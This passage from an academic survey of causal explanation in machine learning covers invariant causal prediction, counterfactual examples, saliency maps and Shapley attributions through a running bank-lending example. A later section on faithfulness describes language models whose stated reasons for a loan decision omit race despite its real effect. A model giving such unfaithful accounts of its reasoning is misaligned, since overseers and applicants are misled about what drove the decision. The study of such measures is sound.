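Explanation and prediction call for different variables. Shmueli describes a study of 461 coin auctions on eBay that tried to find out what determines the final price. The researchers left out the number of bidders because bidders themselves decide whether to take part, even though the number probably affects the price. Someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction would include the number of bidders so far. Conversely, the barrel affects the quality of a wine, but is no use to a forecaster while the grapes are still on the vine. Even missing entries in a company's financial statements may help to predict fraud, even if they don't cause it.

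A forecaster may also do better with an equation known to be wrong. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Expected squared prediction error consists of noise, which would remain even if the model were perfect, bias, which is the average error from using the wrong equation, and variance, which comes from estimating the coefficients from a limited sample. Suppose a variable adds 0.1 to an outcome, but the sample is so small that estimates of this effect typically miss by 0.3. Including the variable adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected squared error, while leaving it out adds only 0.1² = 0.01. A forecaster should therefore leave it out, but someone who wants to know what affects the outcome should keep it.

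This particular conflict goes away with enough data, but even unlimited, noise-free data can leave the best predictor wrong about causal structure. The bank's data are free of noise, and it can have as many records as it likes, but its best predictor still implies that gifts improve repayment. Shmueli quotes the statisticians Konishi and Kitagawa, who suggest that inferring the true structure and predicting may not differ much if the data are unlimited or free of noise, but this can't be right about causal structure.

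Shmueli conjectures that social scientists who test causal hypotheses almost always do so by fitting regressions to observational data, and rely on their theory to justify a causal reading. In the lending example, a researcher with the theory that savings make people more reliable would fit the bank's equation, find a large coefficient on savings and wrongly count the theory as confirmed. The usual measure of explanatory power, R², would not reveal the mistake. R² is the share of the outcome's variation that the fitted equation accounts for, and for the bank's equation it is 1, the highest possible value.

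The statistician Leo Breiman, who argued for prediction, complained that statisticians worked almost exclusively with assumed models of how the data arose and ignored algorithms that treat the process as unknown. In a passage that Shmueli quotes, he advised going for accuracy first and only then trying "to understand why". This order has some merit, because an accurate model can suggest causes that nobody had thought of. The success of the bank's model might lead someone to ask what savings are a sign of, and so to discover the role of caution. But if "why" means why people repay, studying the model more closely won't give the answer, because savings do drive its predictions.

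Far larger models show the same gap. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf's *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes models trained on the orbits of planets that predicted the trajectories accurately, but researchers who probed them found that they had not learned Newtonian mechanics. Models of gene activity in single cells have learned which genes tend to be active together but not which genes regulate which, and they predict the effects of perturbing a cell no better than simpler methods do. Researchers have, however, found features in protein models that match known binding sites. The paper is a position paper that argues for a new kind of model, so Posner, Lei and Schölkopf have a reason to stress the failures, but the experiments on perturbed cells test exactly what a predictive model may get wrong according to Woodward's account.

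### Searching for invariance

If the relation between an outcome and its causes survives changes elsewhere in the system, we can try to find the causes by looking for relations that survive. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a statistical method, *invariant causal prediction*. It needs data from several *environments*, such as regions, periods or experimental conditions. Nobody has to know which variables differ between the environments, or why. The method has three steps:

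1. Take every possible set of inputs, including the empty set. For each one, test whether the same regression, with the same distribution of errors, fits in every environment. Reject the set if the differences are too large to put down to chance.
2. Find the inputs that belong to *every* set that passed. The method names these as causes.
3. For the size of each effect, report a range wide enough to cover the estimates from all the sets that passed.

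Suppose the bank has plenty of records from two regions that are alike except that incomes in the second are 10 higher on average. Savings there are 2 higher on average, and repayment scores 10 higher. There are four sets to test:

- The empty set fails, because average repayment differs between the regions.
- Savings alone fail. Within either region, 1 more in savings goes with less than 5 more in repayment, so the extra 2 in savings can't account for the extra 10.
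- Income alone passes, with a coefficient of 1 in both regions.
- Income and savings together pass, because f makes no errors in either region.

Income belongs to both of the sets that passed, and savings to only one, so the method correctly selects only income. The estimated range for the effect of income has to include both 0.6 and 1. The bank's equation passes a test of invariance here even though savings have no effect on repayment, and only the second step keeps the method from wrongly selecting savings.

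In a third region, incomes are the same as in the first, but employers have paid an extra 3 into everyone's savings. The bank's equation predicts 6 too much for everybody, so income and savings together fail. Income alone still passes, with an estimated effect of 1.

Peters and colleagues prove that if each test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the method has at least a 95% chance of selecting no false causes. The method selects only inputs that belong to every set that passes its test. The set of true causes passes at least 95% of the time, and when it does, no input outside it can be selected. To meet this guarantee, the method often leaves out true causes. With a single environment, there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the method selects no causes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of identifiable causes.

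### Where the method fails

The guarantee depends on two main assumptions. First, the equation for the outcome must be the same in every environment, so no environment may include an intervention on the outcome. If one region's government paid off people's loans, even the true causes would fail the test. Second, the unmeasured influences on the outcome must be independent of its measured causes. Caution, which is unmeasured in the example above, meets this assumption because it is independent of income.

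Suppose instead that cautious people also earn more. A high income is then partly a sign of caution, so within each region 1 more in income goes with more than 1 extra in repayment. But between the first two regions, 10 more in income still goes with exactly 10 more in repayment, so income alone fails the test. Income and savings together still pass, since the bank's equation still makes no errors. The method now wrongly identifies savings as a cause of repayment.

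Peters and colleagues argue that such failures are usually mild. Often every set fails and the method identifies no causes, and under some further assumptions its worst error is to identify indirect causes. The lending example lacks this protection because caution can be calculated exactly from income and savings. If it could only be estimated from them, then with enough data every set would fail. Including the third region would also expose the mistake. So the method is fairly safe when the environments differ in many ways, but a user with only two similar ones has little protection from a hidden common cause. Peters and colleagues also describe a version that allows for hidden common causes but requires much more computation.

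In tests on 100 simulated scenarios, the original method kept the rate of false claims below the intended 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some scenarios. For finding exactly the right set of causes, though, the original method was best in only 23 scenarios, while another method was best in 54.

A harder test used data on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The researchers treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the altered strains as the other. When the method named one gene as a cause of another's activity, they could check the claim against the strain without that gene, which they had kept out of the analysis. Six of the method's eight claims were correct, while random guesses were correct 9% of the time. None of the other methods got more than two of eight right. This is impressive,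 but eight claims are few, and the result depended on a strict requirement that the equations fit well. With a looser requirement, only nine of 21 claims were correct.

Usually no such check is available. Peters and colleagues also analysed 4,739 American school pupils, divided into two environments by distance to the nearest four-year college. The method selected two influences on whether a pupil later got a degree: achievement-test score and whether the father had a degree. They find the effect of the test score plausible. But test scores could easily be like savings in the lending example, because motivation may help a pupil both do well on tests and finish college. One *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) welcomed the method but noted that causal discovery is hard to validate with the data at hand, which leaves analysts unsure whether to trust the output.

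### More records of the same kind

As in the dispute about smoking, a larger survey of the same kind would not help the bank. Suppose there were a second world in which savings do affect repayment, with the true causal equation Y = 0.6I + 2S and everything else unchanged. The bank's records would be identical in both worlds, but after the gift of 3, the applicant's repayment score would be 44 in the first world and 50 in the second. Any single prediction based on the records alone would therefore be off by at least 3 in one of the two worlds.

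Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a general result of this form. They consider all causal models that fit the observations and measure how often two of them disagree about what an intervention would do. In the worst case, any method that learns only from observations will be wrong at least half as often as the two most conflicting models disagree. This limit depends on which combinations of values appear in the data, not on the number of records.

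They also trained image-recognition networks on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink varied with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on pictures kept out of training. When the researchers edited individual digits, the networks gave the wrong answer for the digit's shape in 26% of cases, as often as answers based on hue would have been wrong. This shows why methods like invariant causal prediction need environments in which hue and size don't always vary together, though the experiment didn't test invariant causal prediction itself.

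Khanzadeh and colleagues choose interventions instead of waiting for suitable environments. Their procedure finds an intervention on which the remaining candidate models disagree, carries it out and discards the candidates that predicted the result incorrectly. It stops when the remaining candidates agree about every intervention up to a chosen size, which took 13.6 edits per picture on average. The resulting guarantee holds only if the true model was among the original candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit on which every candidate relied, 20 random checks refuted 69% of the guarantees about that unit. Someone must also be able to intervene. To learn how savings affect repayment, the bank would have to give money to randomly chosen borrowers and wait to see who repaid.

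## Explaining one output by changing the inputs

The bank's model is much easier to experiment on than its borrowers, because an employee only has to type in a different number. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, argues that explaining a model's predictions always means answering causal questions about the model, and that simple experiments of this kind can meet Woodward's definition. Suppose a model diagnoses Jack with a rare disease. He has no symptoms and the treatment is dangerous, so he and his doctor want to know why the model returned this diagnosis. They can run the model on an invented patient who matches Jack in every input except a lower heart rate. If the diagnosis changes, Jack's heart rate was a cause of his original diagnosis.

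Watson also allows a comparison with a real patient who resembles Jack but got a different diagnosis. This is weaker evidence because two real patients usually differ in several inputs at once, while we can invent a patient who differs from Jack in exactly one. A hidden common cause can't mislead us, because a fixed model's output depends only on the inputs we give it.

### Do inputs cause outputs?

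Some philosophers deny that a model's inputs cause its outputs. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that a learned model is an abstract object, because training fits a mathematical function to data and we want to understand how that function behaves. On this view, it is a fact of arithmetic that the bank's model gives 44 for an income of 40 and savings of 10, and no event causes it.

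He also argues from the nature of software, which several philosophers regard as a specification that many different machines can carry out. If a faulty memory chip makes one of the bank's computers display 54, the model's output for this applicant is still 44, and the computer has made an error. So although there are causes in the machine that runs the model, Buijsman thinks that, strictly speaking, we can't talk about causes in the model itself.

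Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher take the opposite view. They hold that feeding a mammogram into a neural network is a causal process, and so are the operations of each layer. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that such talk is "purely analogical", because the layers pass on numbers rather than physical quantities. The computer's circuits do contain real causal processes, but Páez thinks they don't help, because nobody could match them to the network's mathematical operations and each run may use different physical parts.

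Páez is attacking theories that require a cause to transmit something physical to its effect. The objection has less force against Woodward, who requires only that an intervention on one variable would change the other, and Páez grants that a theory like Woodward's suits machine learning better. When an employee changes the income field from 40 to 41 and runs the program again, the number on the screen changes from 44 to 44.6. The keystroke and the display are both physical events, but the employee doesn't need to know which transistors connect them, just as the gardener doesn't need to know the plant's biochemistry.

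For a running program, then, inputs do cause outputs. Buijsman also allows what-if questions about the abstract function. He holds that an explanation shows how one thing depends on another, and that causal dependence is only one kind. In pure mathematics this view leads to strange questions, such as what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5, and Baron, Colyvan and Ripley use impossible worlds to answer them. We don't need impossible worlds to ask what the bank's function gives for an income of 41, because we only have to evaluate the same function at another point.

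Buijsman restates Woodward's four conditions on an intervention without the word "cause" and finds that a change to an input still meets them. We can set the income field to any value, whatever it contained before. The change affects the output only through the function, and we can leave the other fields alone.

Without causation, however, it is unclear why explanations should run in only one direction. The savings explain the prediction and not the other way round, even though we can rearrange the bank's equation as S = (f − 0.6I)/2 and infer savings of 10 from a prediction of 44 and an income of 40. Some philosophers answer that the backward question is indeterminate, since many inputs would produce any given output. Buijsman rejects this answer because we can ask for the closest input that would produce the output, and programs can find it. He appeals instead to the order of execution.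 A program reads its inputs before computing the prediction, so overwriting the prediction with 50 leaves the savings field at 10.

This solves the problem, but only by taking the direction from running programs, where ordinary causation determines it. The dispute therefore makes little difference to how we should test an explanation of a single output, but it matters more for facts about all possible models. Buijsman's example is a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues that no model can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once, except in special cases. The theorem explains why a model that is perfectly fair by one definition is unfair by another, and this explanation doesn't involve any input or order of execution.

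### Counterfactual examples

In 2018, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed what has become one of the most popular forms of explanation. Under their definition, which Buijsman quotes, an explanation states that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values. It also states that the model would have returned a different score p′ if those variables had had certain other values and everything else had stayed the same. The altered input is a *counterfactual example*.

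Suppose the bank approves a loan if the predicted score is at least 47. It refuses our applicant, whose score is 44. The prediction would have been 27 + 20 = 47 with an income of 45, or 24 + 23 = 47 with savings of 11.5. Either change gives a counterfactual example.

Wachter and colleagues also give an algorithm that searches for the closest altered input with the desired output. To calculate distance, it divides the change in each variable by a measure of how much that variable differs between people (the median distance from the median) and adds up the results. If this measure is 10 for income and 2.5 for savings, the extra income has a distance of 5/10 = 0.5 and the extra savings a distance of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, so the bank will tell the applicant about income. If savings varied twice as much among borrowers, the savings distance would fall to 0.3 and the bank would tell the applicant about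 savings instead, even though the model's equation would be the same.

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, object to offering only such examples. They imagine a bank that refuses a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000 but would have approved an income of $35,000. The example doesn't show whether the model's score rises steadily with income or stays flat until $35,000, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if the applicant had also enrolled on an MBA. It also doesn't show how much each input matters or how the inputs interact, and it may leave out important causes. White and d'Avila Garcez ask us to imagine physicists who listed such instances but never looked for the equation behind them.

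In our example, too, an applicant who learns only that an income of 45 would have been enough can't tell the bank's actual rule from one that ignores savings, or even from one that refuses everybody who earns more than 50.

Buijsman thinks that a counterfactual example explains something only if it suggests a generalization. If a baseball breaks a window, learning that the window would have survived a slower throw is informative, because we already know that a ball breaks glass above a certain speed. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, because the ball would have dropped to the ground before reaching it, but someone who didn't know that reason would learn almost nothing from this example.

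People can also guess the wrong generalization. One image classifier labels a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classifies the picture correctly if the shovel is red or blue. This small change is illuminating only if we suspect that the classifier treats pictures dominated by yellow as bananas. Proponents of counterfactual examples usually restrict the search to plausible inputs to avoid freakish cases, but that would not exclude a photograph of a yellow shovel.

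### Rules and decision trees

Buijsman's own definition applies Woodward's to the model instead of the world, and it starts from a generalization. Let b be the model and x₁ the actual input. A rule G explains the output b(x₁) if G gives that output, within a chosen margin of error, and also gives the correct output for at least one other input x₂ where the model's output differs from b(x₁).

It has the same weakness as the original. The rule "approve only if income is exactly 45" gives the right decision for our applicant at incomes of 40 and 45, so it passes. The neighbourhood requirement that ruled out the false formula for the spring doesn't rule out this rule, which correctly refuses every income close to 40. When the output is a yes or a no, the neighbourhood has to extend beyond the point where the decision changes. The first rule then fails because it refuses an income of 46, while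 the rule "with savings of 10, approve any income of 45 or more" passes.

Buijsman also accepts decision trees that imitate an opaque model. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict, so the branches the applicant didn't take usually cover alternative outcomes. A tree for the bank's model might first check savings and approve applicants with at least 11.5. It would then check the income of the others, approve those with at least 45 and refuse the rest.

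For our applicant, this tree gives the right decision after any change to income alone or to savings alone, but it can give the wrong one when both change. At an income of 43 and savings of 11, the model's prediction is 25.8 + 22 = 47.8, so the bank approves the loan, but the tree refuses it.

Such mistakes are unavoidable in a simplified copy. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, so we wouldn't need the original. Páez infers that simplified copies are always false and so can't be scientific explanations, which have to be true. But a tree that is false of the model as a whole can be exactly right over the range of changes someone is asking about. Such a tree meets Woodward's definition, provided whoever offers it makes clear where it stops working.

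LORE is a program that produces rules for individual decisions. In Buijsman's example, a model refuses someone a loan, and LORE gives the rule that the model refuses clerks under 26 with an income of 800 and no car. LORE separately gives the changes that would have led to approval, which are an income over 900 or being an employer. Neither rule covers incomes between 800 and 900. Buijsman concludes that LORE falls just short of giving explanations, because no single rule covers both the actual case and an alternative.

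This reason isn't persuasive, since he accepts that the rules other programs extract, taken together, count as an explanation. The gap itself is a better reason, because an applicant who earns 850 can't work out the decision from either rule, and one who earns 800 can't tell whether a rise of 50 would be enough.

White and d'Avila Garcez designed a program, CLEAR, to satisfy Woodward's definition. It creates many artificial inputs close to the actual one, runs the model on them and fits an equation to the results. It then compares the equation with counterfactual examples found by running the model. In one case, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. With the person's marital status changed to married, the output rose to 0.57. CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61, an error of 0.04.

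Reporting this error is an advantage. Watson complains that most methods of explaining models don't estimate how often they are wrong, so nobody can test their explanations severely. However, an accurate equation may contain exponents and interaction terms that few bank customers could follow. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest giving the full equation to data scientists and a simpler account to customers.

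### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* is a copy of an image in which the pixels that most affect a classifier's output stand out. Many methods calculate the map from the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. For the bank's model, the gradient is 0.6 for income and 2 for savings, so a saliency map of the application form would shade the savings field more darkly.

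Buijsman concludes that saliency maps don't explain outputs, because they show which inputs are relevant but not how the output depends on them, and they include no alternative input with its output. He makes a similar complaint about Fong and Vedaldi's definition, which counts any rule that predicts the model's response as an explanation. A list of all the images that a classifier labels as robins would qualify, but a child who asks why a bird is a robin wants to hear about its red breast, not see a list of other robins.

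The verdict is right about the pictures, since shading the pixels throws away most of the numerical information, but it underrates the numbers themselves. Someone who knows that the prediction is 44 and the gradient's components are 0.6 and 2 can work out the effect of any small change to the application. For the bank's linear model, they can do the same for large changes. For a neural network, the gradient may be accurate only for changes too small to alter the label, in which case it explains the score but not the decision.

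Saliency maps can still reveal that a model relies on the wrong thing. Buijsman mentions a classifier that used fingers to identify tench. Anglers prize the fish, and the training photographs almost always showed someone holding one. In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi describe a classifier of farm animals that made no mistakes on its training images but mislabelled every horse in a later test. In the training data, all the horse pictures and no others had a small watermark. A saliency map that highlighted the watermark would have exposed the problem, even if it didn't explain any output in Woodward's sense. Other methods assign each input a numerical share of the prediction, which raises different difficulties when the inputs are correlated.

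### Genuine but incomplete information

Baron defends counterfactual examples against the charge that they might not be about causes. He uses Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which requires that some change to the input alone would change the output. If a counterfactual example changes only an applicant's income and turns a refusal into an approval, income meets this definition.

Many counterfactual examples change several inputs at once, sometimes more than twenty. Baron treats the changed inputs as a single variable. If raising income and moving to another suburb would together lead to an approval, but neither would alone, income and suburb are each *part of a cause*. On this view, every counterfactual example contains causal information.

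The information may still be incomplete. Baron imagines a model with only two alternative inputs, each of which changes one variable from the actual input and reverses the output. Both variables are causes, but the search returns only the closer alternative. In the lending example, the applicant learns about income but not savings.

In Baron's more troubling case, Alex suspects that a bank's model refused him a loan because of his race. Suppose he is right, but the bank has chosen a measure of distance on which any change to race counts as larger than any change to income, savings or debt. Changes to race will then never appear among the closest examples as long as some other change would also reverse the decision. Everything the bank tells Alex is true, but he doesn't learn the one fact that would let him contest the decision. Even an honest bank may leave race out, because many search programs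 exclude changes that a person can't make.

Baron's remedy is to give people two lists. The first contains practical counterfactual examples, though whether people should act on them is a further question. The second is guaranteed to contain every cause and every part of a cause, found by trying all possible changes to all possible groups of inputs. Baron acknowledges that nobody has shown this is computationally feasible. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million groups to test, each with many possible values.

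Baron's procedure also needs a correction, because it records every input in any group that can change the output. Suppose the model ignores race. Changing race and income together can still turn a refusal into an approval, because the change in income is enough by itself, and the procedure would then list race as part of a cause. This is the problem of the spring's colour again, and here it could lead someone to sue a bank for no reason. We should count an input as part of a cause only if, in some group of changes that produces an approval, undoing the change to that input and keeping the rest would bring back the refusal. A search for the closest example already avoids the mistake, because changing race would add to the distance without affecting the output.

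With this correction, Baron and his opponents disagree less than they seem to. Baron tests whether counterfactual examples identify causes, and they do. Buijsman, like White and d'Avila Garcez, tests whether the examples also describe how the output depends on those causes, which they usually don't. Baron regards knowing a cause as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation in Woodward's sense.

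### The explanation game

If a model's full equation is too complicated and a single example gives too little information, someone has to choose an explanation between these extremes. Watson and Floridi treat this choice as an idealized game in which players work together, through questions and answers, to find the best explanation of a prediction. The players judge each candidate by its accuracy, its simplicity and its relevance to the person asking. In Watson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), this person, Alice, sets limits on how much error, complexity and irrelevance she will accept.

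The goal of the game is to find the *Pareto frontier*, the set of explanations that we can't improve in accuracy, simplicity or relevance without making them worse in another of these respects. The game doesn't combine the three into one score. In the lending example, "approve if 0.6I + 2S is at least 47" is perfectly accurate. "With savings of 10, approve any income of 45 or more" is simpler but covers fewer cases. Both can be on the frontier. "Approve any income of 45 or more, whatever the savings" is about as simple as the second rule but wrong about many people, so it is off the frontier.

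Watson and Floridi measure relevance with decision theory, which ranks actions by how good each possible outcome is and how likely the person thinks it is. The rule about income is useful to an applicant deciding whether to look for a better-paid job, but may be worthless to one deciding whether to sue the bank. The players can also go through several rounds in which they describe the inputs more or less abstractly. Watson and Floridi state conditions under which the game is almost certain to reach the best available explanations in a reasonable computing time.

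The game shows why the bank's refusal has no single best explanation, even though the facts about the model are the same for everyone. But relevance is a risky criterion when people don't know what to ask. Alex's suspicion makes race relevant to him. An applicant without that suspicion would have no reason to consider an explanation that mentions race more relevant than one that mentions income, and might never learn whether race affected the decision. A complete list of causes, if anyone could compute it, would protect this applicant better.

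### What people learn from explanations

An explanation that answers what-if questions should help people predict what the model will do with other inputs. Buijsman reports that experiments testing this, by Lim and colleagues in 2009 and Lim and Dey in 2013, found that people predicted a system's behaviour most accurately when they had seen the rules behind its outputs.

In 2021, Van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples, using a system that advises people on insulin doses. One group of participants saw the advice without explanation. A second group saw two counterfactual cases for each decision, with the most relevant variable highlighted. A third group saw a rule for each decision, for instance that the system would have advised a normal dose if alcohol intake had been one unit or less. The researchers then tested whether participants could identify the factor behind a decision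 and predict the system's advice.

Participants who saw two cases did no better on either test than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules were significantly better at identifying the factor, but no better at predicting the advice. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect the rules were too narrow, because each applied to only one decision.

Buijsman takes these results to support his view that explanations need generalizations. They show that two examples per decision can be useless. But predicting the system's behaviour is the test closest to Woodward's definition, and the rules failed that test too. The rules, like the examples, described what the system would have done in other circumstances, so the experiment compared two ways of conveying counterfactual information. Its results fit the requirement that a rule cover a wide enough range of inputs better than they fit the claim that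 any rule is enough.

People look for generalizations even when nobody gives them one. Chromik and colleagues found in 2021 that users who saw a series of explanations for single predictions drew general conclusions that were typically wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues found in 2020 that users struggle to generalize from saliency maps. So a bank that explains each decision accurately may still leave its customers with false beliefs about the model.

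More recent work casts doubt on the search for the smallest change. Baron reports that Delaney and colleagues found in 2022 that people tend to think of typical alternative cases rather than minimally different ones. An applicant might learn more from a description of a typical successful applicant than from a description of one who only just succeeded. Kirfel and Liefgreen found in 2021 that people are more satisfied with explanations they can act on, though people can be satisfied with an explanation without understanding it.

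### The reasons language models give

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and it can also generate an explanation of its answer on request. Suppose a bank uses one to assess a loan application, and it recommends refusal, giving the reason that the applicant's income is too low. We can test this explanation by changing the application. If the explanation is correct, raising the income should change the recommendation, at least sometimes. If changing the applicant's race also changes the recommendation, the explanation is incomplete.

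*Walk the Talk?* (2025) turns this idea into a measure of whether a model's explanations are *faithful*. For each concept in a question, such as income or race, it compares the concept's actual causal effect on the model's answers with the effect that the model's explanations imply. The implied effect depends on how likely the explanations are to indicate that the concept influenced the answer, both for the original question and for altered versions in which the concept has a different value. Explanations are faithful to the extent that the actual and implied effects match across the concepts.

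The table gives invented figures for two language models whose answers depend on the same concepts to the same degree but whose explanations differ.

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that mention it, model A | Explanations that mention it, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 90% | 90% |
| Savings | 0.1 | 80% | 10% |
| Race | 0.4 | 0% | 70% |

The match, measured by the correlation between effects and mentions, is 1 for model B and about −0.2 for model A. A loan officer who read only the explanations might well prefer model A, because income and savings are respectable reasons for refusing a loan. The difference in match appears only when someone changes the applications and runs the models again.

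*Walk the Talk?* defines faithfulness both for a single question and for a whole dataset. The dataset figure helps in choosing between models, but it is an average, and it can be good even when the explanations for some questions are badly misleading. Someone who wants to contest a particular refusal needs the figure for that one question.

Altering a text is also harder than altering a number in a form. Changing an applicant's race may require changing a name or rewriting a sentence, and the new wording may suggest a different age or level of education. The answer could then change for a reason other than race, which would violate Woodward's condition that an intervention affect the outcome only through the variable being changed. An experimenter can reduce this risk by trying several wordings.

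Explanations that are perfectly faithful by this measure may still be incomplete in Woodward's sense. Model B's explanations mention the right concepts about as often as they should, but an applicant who reads that their income was too low still doesn't know what income would have been enough. A more demanding test would be to give people the explanation and ask them to predict the model's answer for incomes of 42 and 45.

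## Dividing a prediction among correlated inputs

An attribution divides a prediction among the inputs, giving each input a number. The average prediction for the bank's borrowers might be 34, while our applicant's is 44. The bank could then tell the applicant how many of the 10 extra points came from income and how many from savings. An attribution is shorter than a rule and, unlike a single counterfactual example, covers every input. But people who earn more also tend to save more, and when two inputs vary together, the bank could defensibly divide the 10 points between them in several ways.

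The usual method comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee popularized the idea in machine learning in 2017 with a program called SHAP, which treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

### Averaging over the orders

Start with the average prediction, 34, and add the applicant's inputs one at a time until the prediction reaches 44. An input's contribution is the change when we add it. Since this can depend on which inputs are already there, the *Shapley value* is the average of the input's contributions over all possible orders. Let v(I) be the prediction when we have added only income, v(S) when we have added only savings, v(I, S) when we have added both and v(∅) when we have added neither. With two inputs there are two orders, so

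income's share = ½[v(I) − v(∅)] + ½[v(I, S) − v(S)],

and likewise for savings. In each order the two contributions add up to 10, so the shares do too.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) lists the properties that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the whole difference, inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, and an input that never contributes gets nothing. If we add two models together, each input's share in the combined model is the sum of its shares in the two models. No other division has all four properties, but this result takes v as given. The bank's program needs two numbers to run, so to calculate v(I) we have to decide what to put in the savings field.

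### Three ways to fill the empty field

Suppose that income and caution are both normally distributed, income with mean 30 and variance 100, and caution with mean 2 and variance 4. Savings then have mean 8 and variance 0.04 × 100 + 4 = 8, and the mean prediction is 18 + 16 = 34. If K stands for the inputs we have added, x_K for the applicant's values of them and R for the rest, the three definitions in common use are:

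- marginal: v(K) = E[f(x_K, X_R)]
- conditional: v(K) = E[f(x_K, X_R) | X_K = x_K]
- causal: v(K) = E[f(x_K, X_R) | do(X_K = x_K)]

The marginal method fills the empty field with the values of randomly chosen borrowers and averages the resulting predictions. The average is 24 + 2 × 8 = 40 when only income is added and 0.6 × 30 + 20 = 38 when only savings are added. Income contributes 6 and savings 4, whichever is added first. For any linear model, an input's marginal share is its coefficient times its difference from its mean, here 0.6 × 10 for income and 2 × 2 for savings.

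The conditional method uses only borrowers who match the applicant on the inputs already added. Borrowers with an income of 40 have average savings of 10, so v(I) = 24 + 20 = 44. To find v(S), we need the average income of borrowers with savings of 10. For normal variables, we divide the covariance of income and savings by the variance of savings, multiply by the distance of savings from their mean, and add the mean income: 30 + (20/8) × 2 = 35. So v(S) = 21 + 20 = 41. Income contributes 10 if we add it first and 3 if we add it second, which averages to 6.5. Savings contribute 7 if we add them first and 0 if we add them second, which averages to 3.5.

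The causal method intervenes to set the added inputs and lets the others respond. Setting income to 40 raises average savings to 10, so v(I) is again 44. But setting savings to 10 has no effect on income, so v(S) = 18 + 20 = 38. Income contributes 10 points when added first and 6 when added second, so it gets the average, 8. Savings contribute 4 when added first and nothing when added second, so they get 2.

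We can also apply the causal method to the repayment score instead of the prediction. If we set income to 40, the expected score is 40 + 4 = 44, and if we set savings to 10, it stays at 34.

| Method | v(I) | v(S) | Income's share | Savings' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 40 | 38 | 6 | 4 |
| Conditional | 44 | 41 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Causal | 44 | 38 | 8 | 2 |
| Causal, for repayment | 44 | 34 | 10 | 0 |

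The marginal shares are about the application form. If someone replaced the number in the income field with a random borrower's income and left the savings field alone, the prediction would fall by 6 on average. The causal shares are about what the model would predict if the applicant's real income or savings were different. The last row is about what would happen to repayment, and only there do savings get nothing. (A model's response to a changed input reveals a direct cause of the outcome only under strong conditions, which Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, set out.)

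The conditional shares measure how far someone who has seen only part of the application should revise their expectation of the prediction when they see the rest. They involve no intervention, so they aren't answers to what-if questions in Woodward's sense. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that the marginal and conditional values are equal only when the inputs are independent, and that the choice between them often matters more than any other modelling decision.

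### The form and the applicant

The theory behind SHAP was based on conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so the SHAP software used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the software should use marginal averages and that the theory was mistaken. They distinguished the applicant's real income from the number in the income field. Overwriting the number leaves the savings field unchanged, so the marginal average is the right one for an intervention on the model's inputs. Computing it doesn't require knowing how income and savings are related in the world.

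They give an example in which the conditional method clearly misdescribes a program. The program takes two inputs, each 1 or 0, and returns the first. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average. The conditional method credits each input with ¼, because seeing the second reveals the first. The marginal method correctly credits the full ½ to the first input and nothing to the second.

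This matters to Alex, who suspects that the bank's model used his race. A conditional attribution could give race a share of his refusal even if the model never read it, so he could not cite that share as proof that it did. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, see a use for such attributions. They trained a model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, without giving it body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, the conditional method gave it a share anyway. The method could likewise reveal that a bank's model relies on stand-ins for race, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler checks of correlation could too.

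Janzing and colleagues also compared the methods on linear models fitted to smartphone data and found the marginal values more accurate. But they measured accuracy against the coefficient times the input's difference from its mean, which is the marginal formula itself. The test therefore confirms that the software works but doesn't show which formula we should use.

Heskes and colleagues defend the causal method with a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal method attributes both predictions mainly to the temperature, in almost the same way, although 13 degrees is low for October and high for December. The causal method attributes part of the prediction to the season, because the season affects the temperature, so it explains the two days differently.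 Heskes and colleagues argue that this is closer to how people explain things, which is by comparison with what is normal, but they leave it to future studies to check whether users agree.

Their method can also separate an input's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other inputs. When we add income first, 6 of its 10 points come through the income field and 4 through higher savings. When we add it second, all 6 come through the income field. Income's share of 8 consists of 6 direct points and 2 indirect ones. An applicant who wants to know how the program used the number on the form needs the 6 direct points. One who wants to know how a different career would have changed the prediction needs both parts. Janzing and Heskes disagree more about which of these questions an explanation should answer than about the mathematics.

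### True to the data

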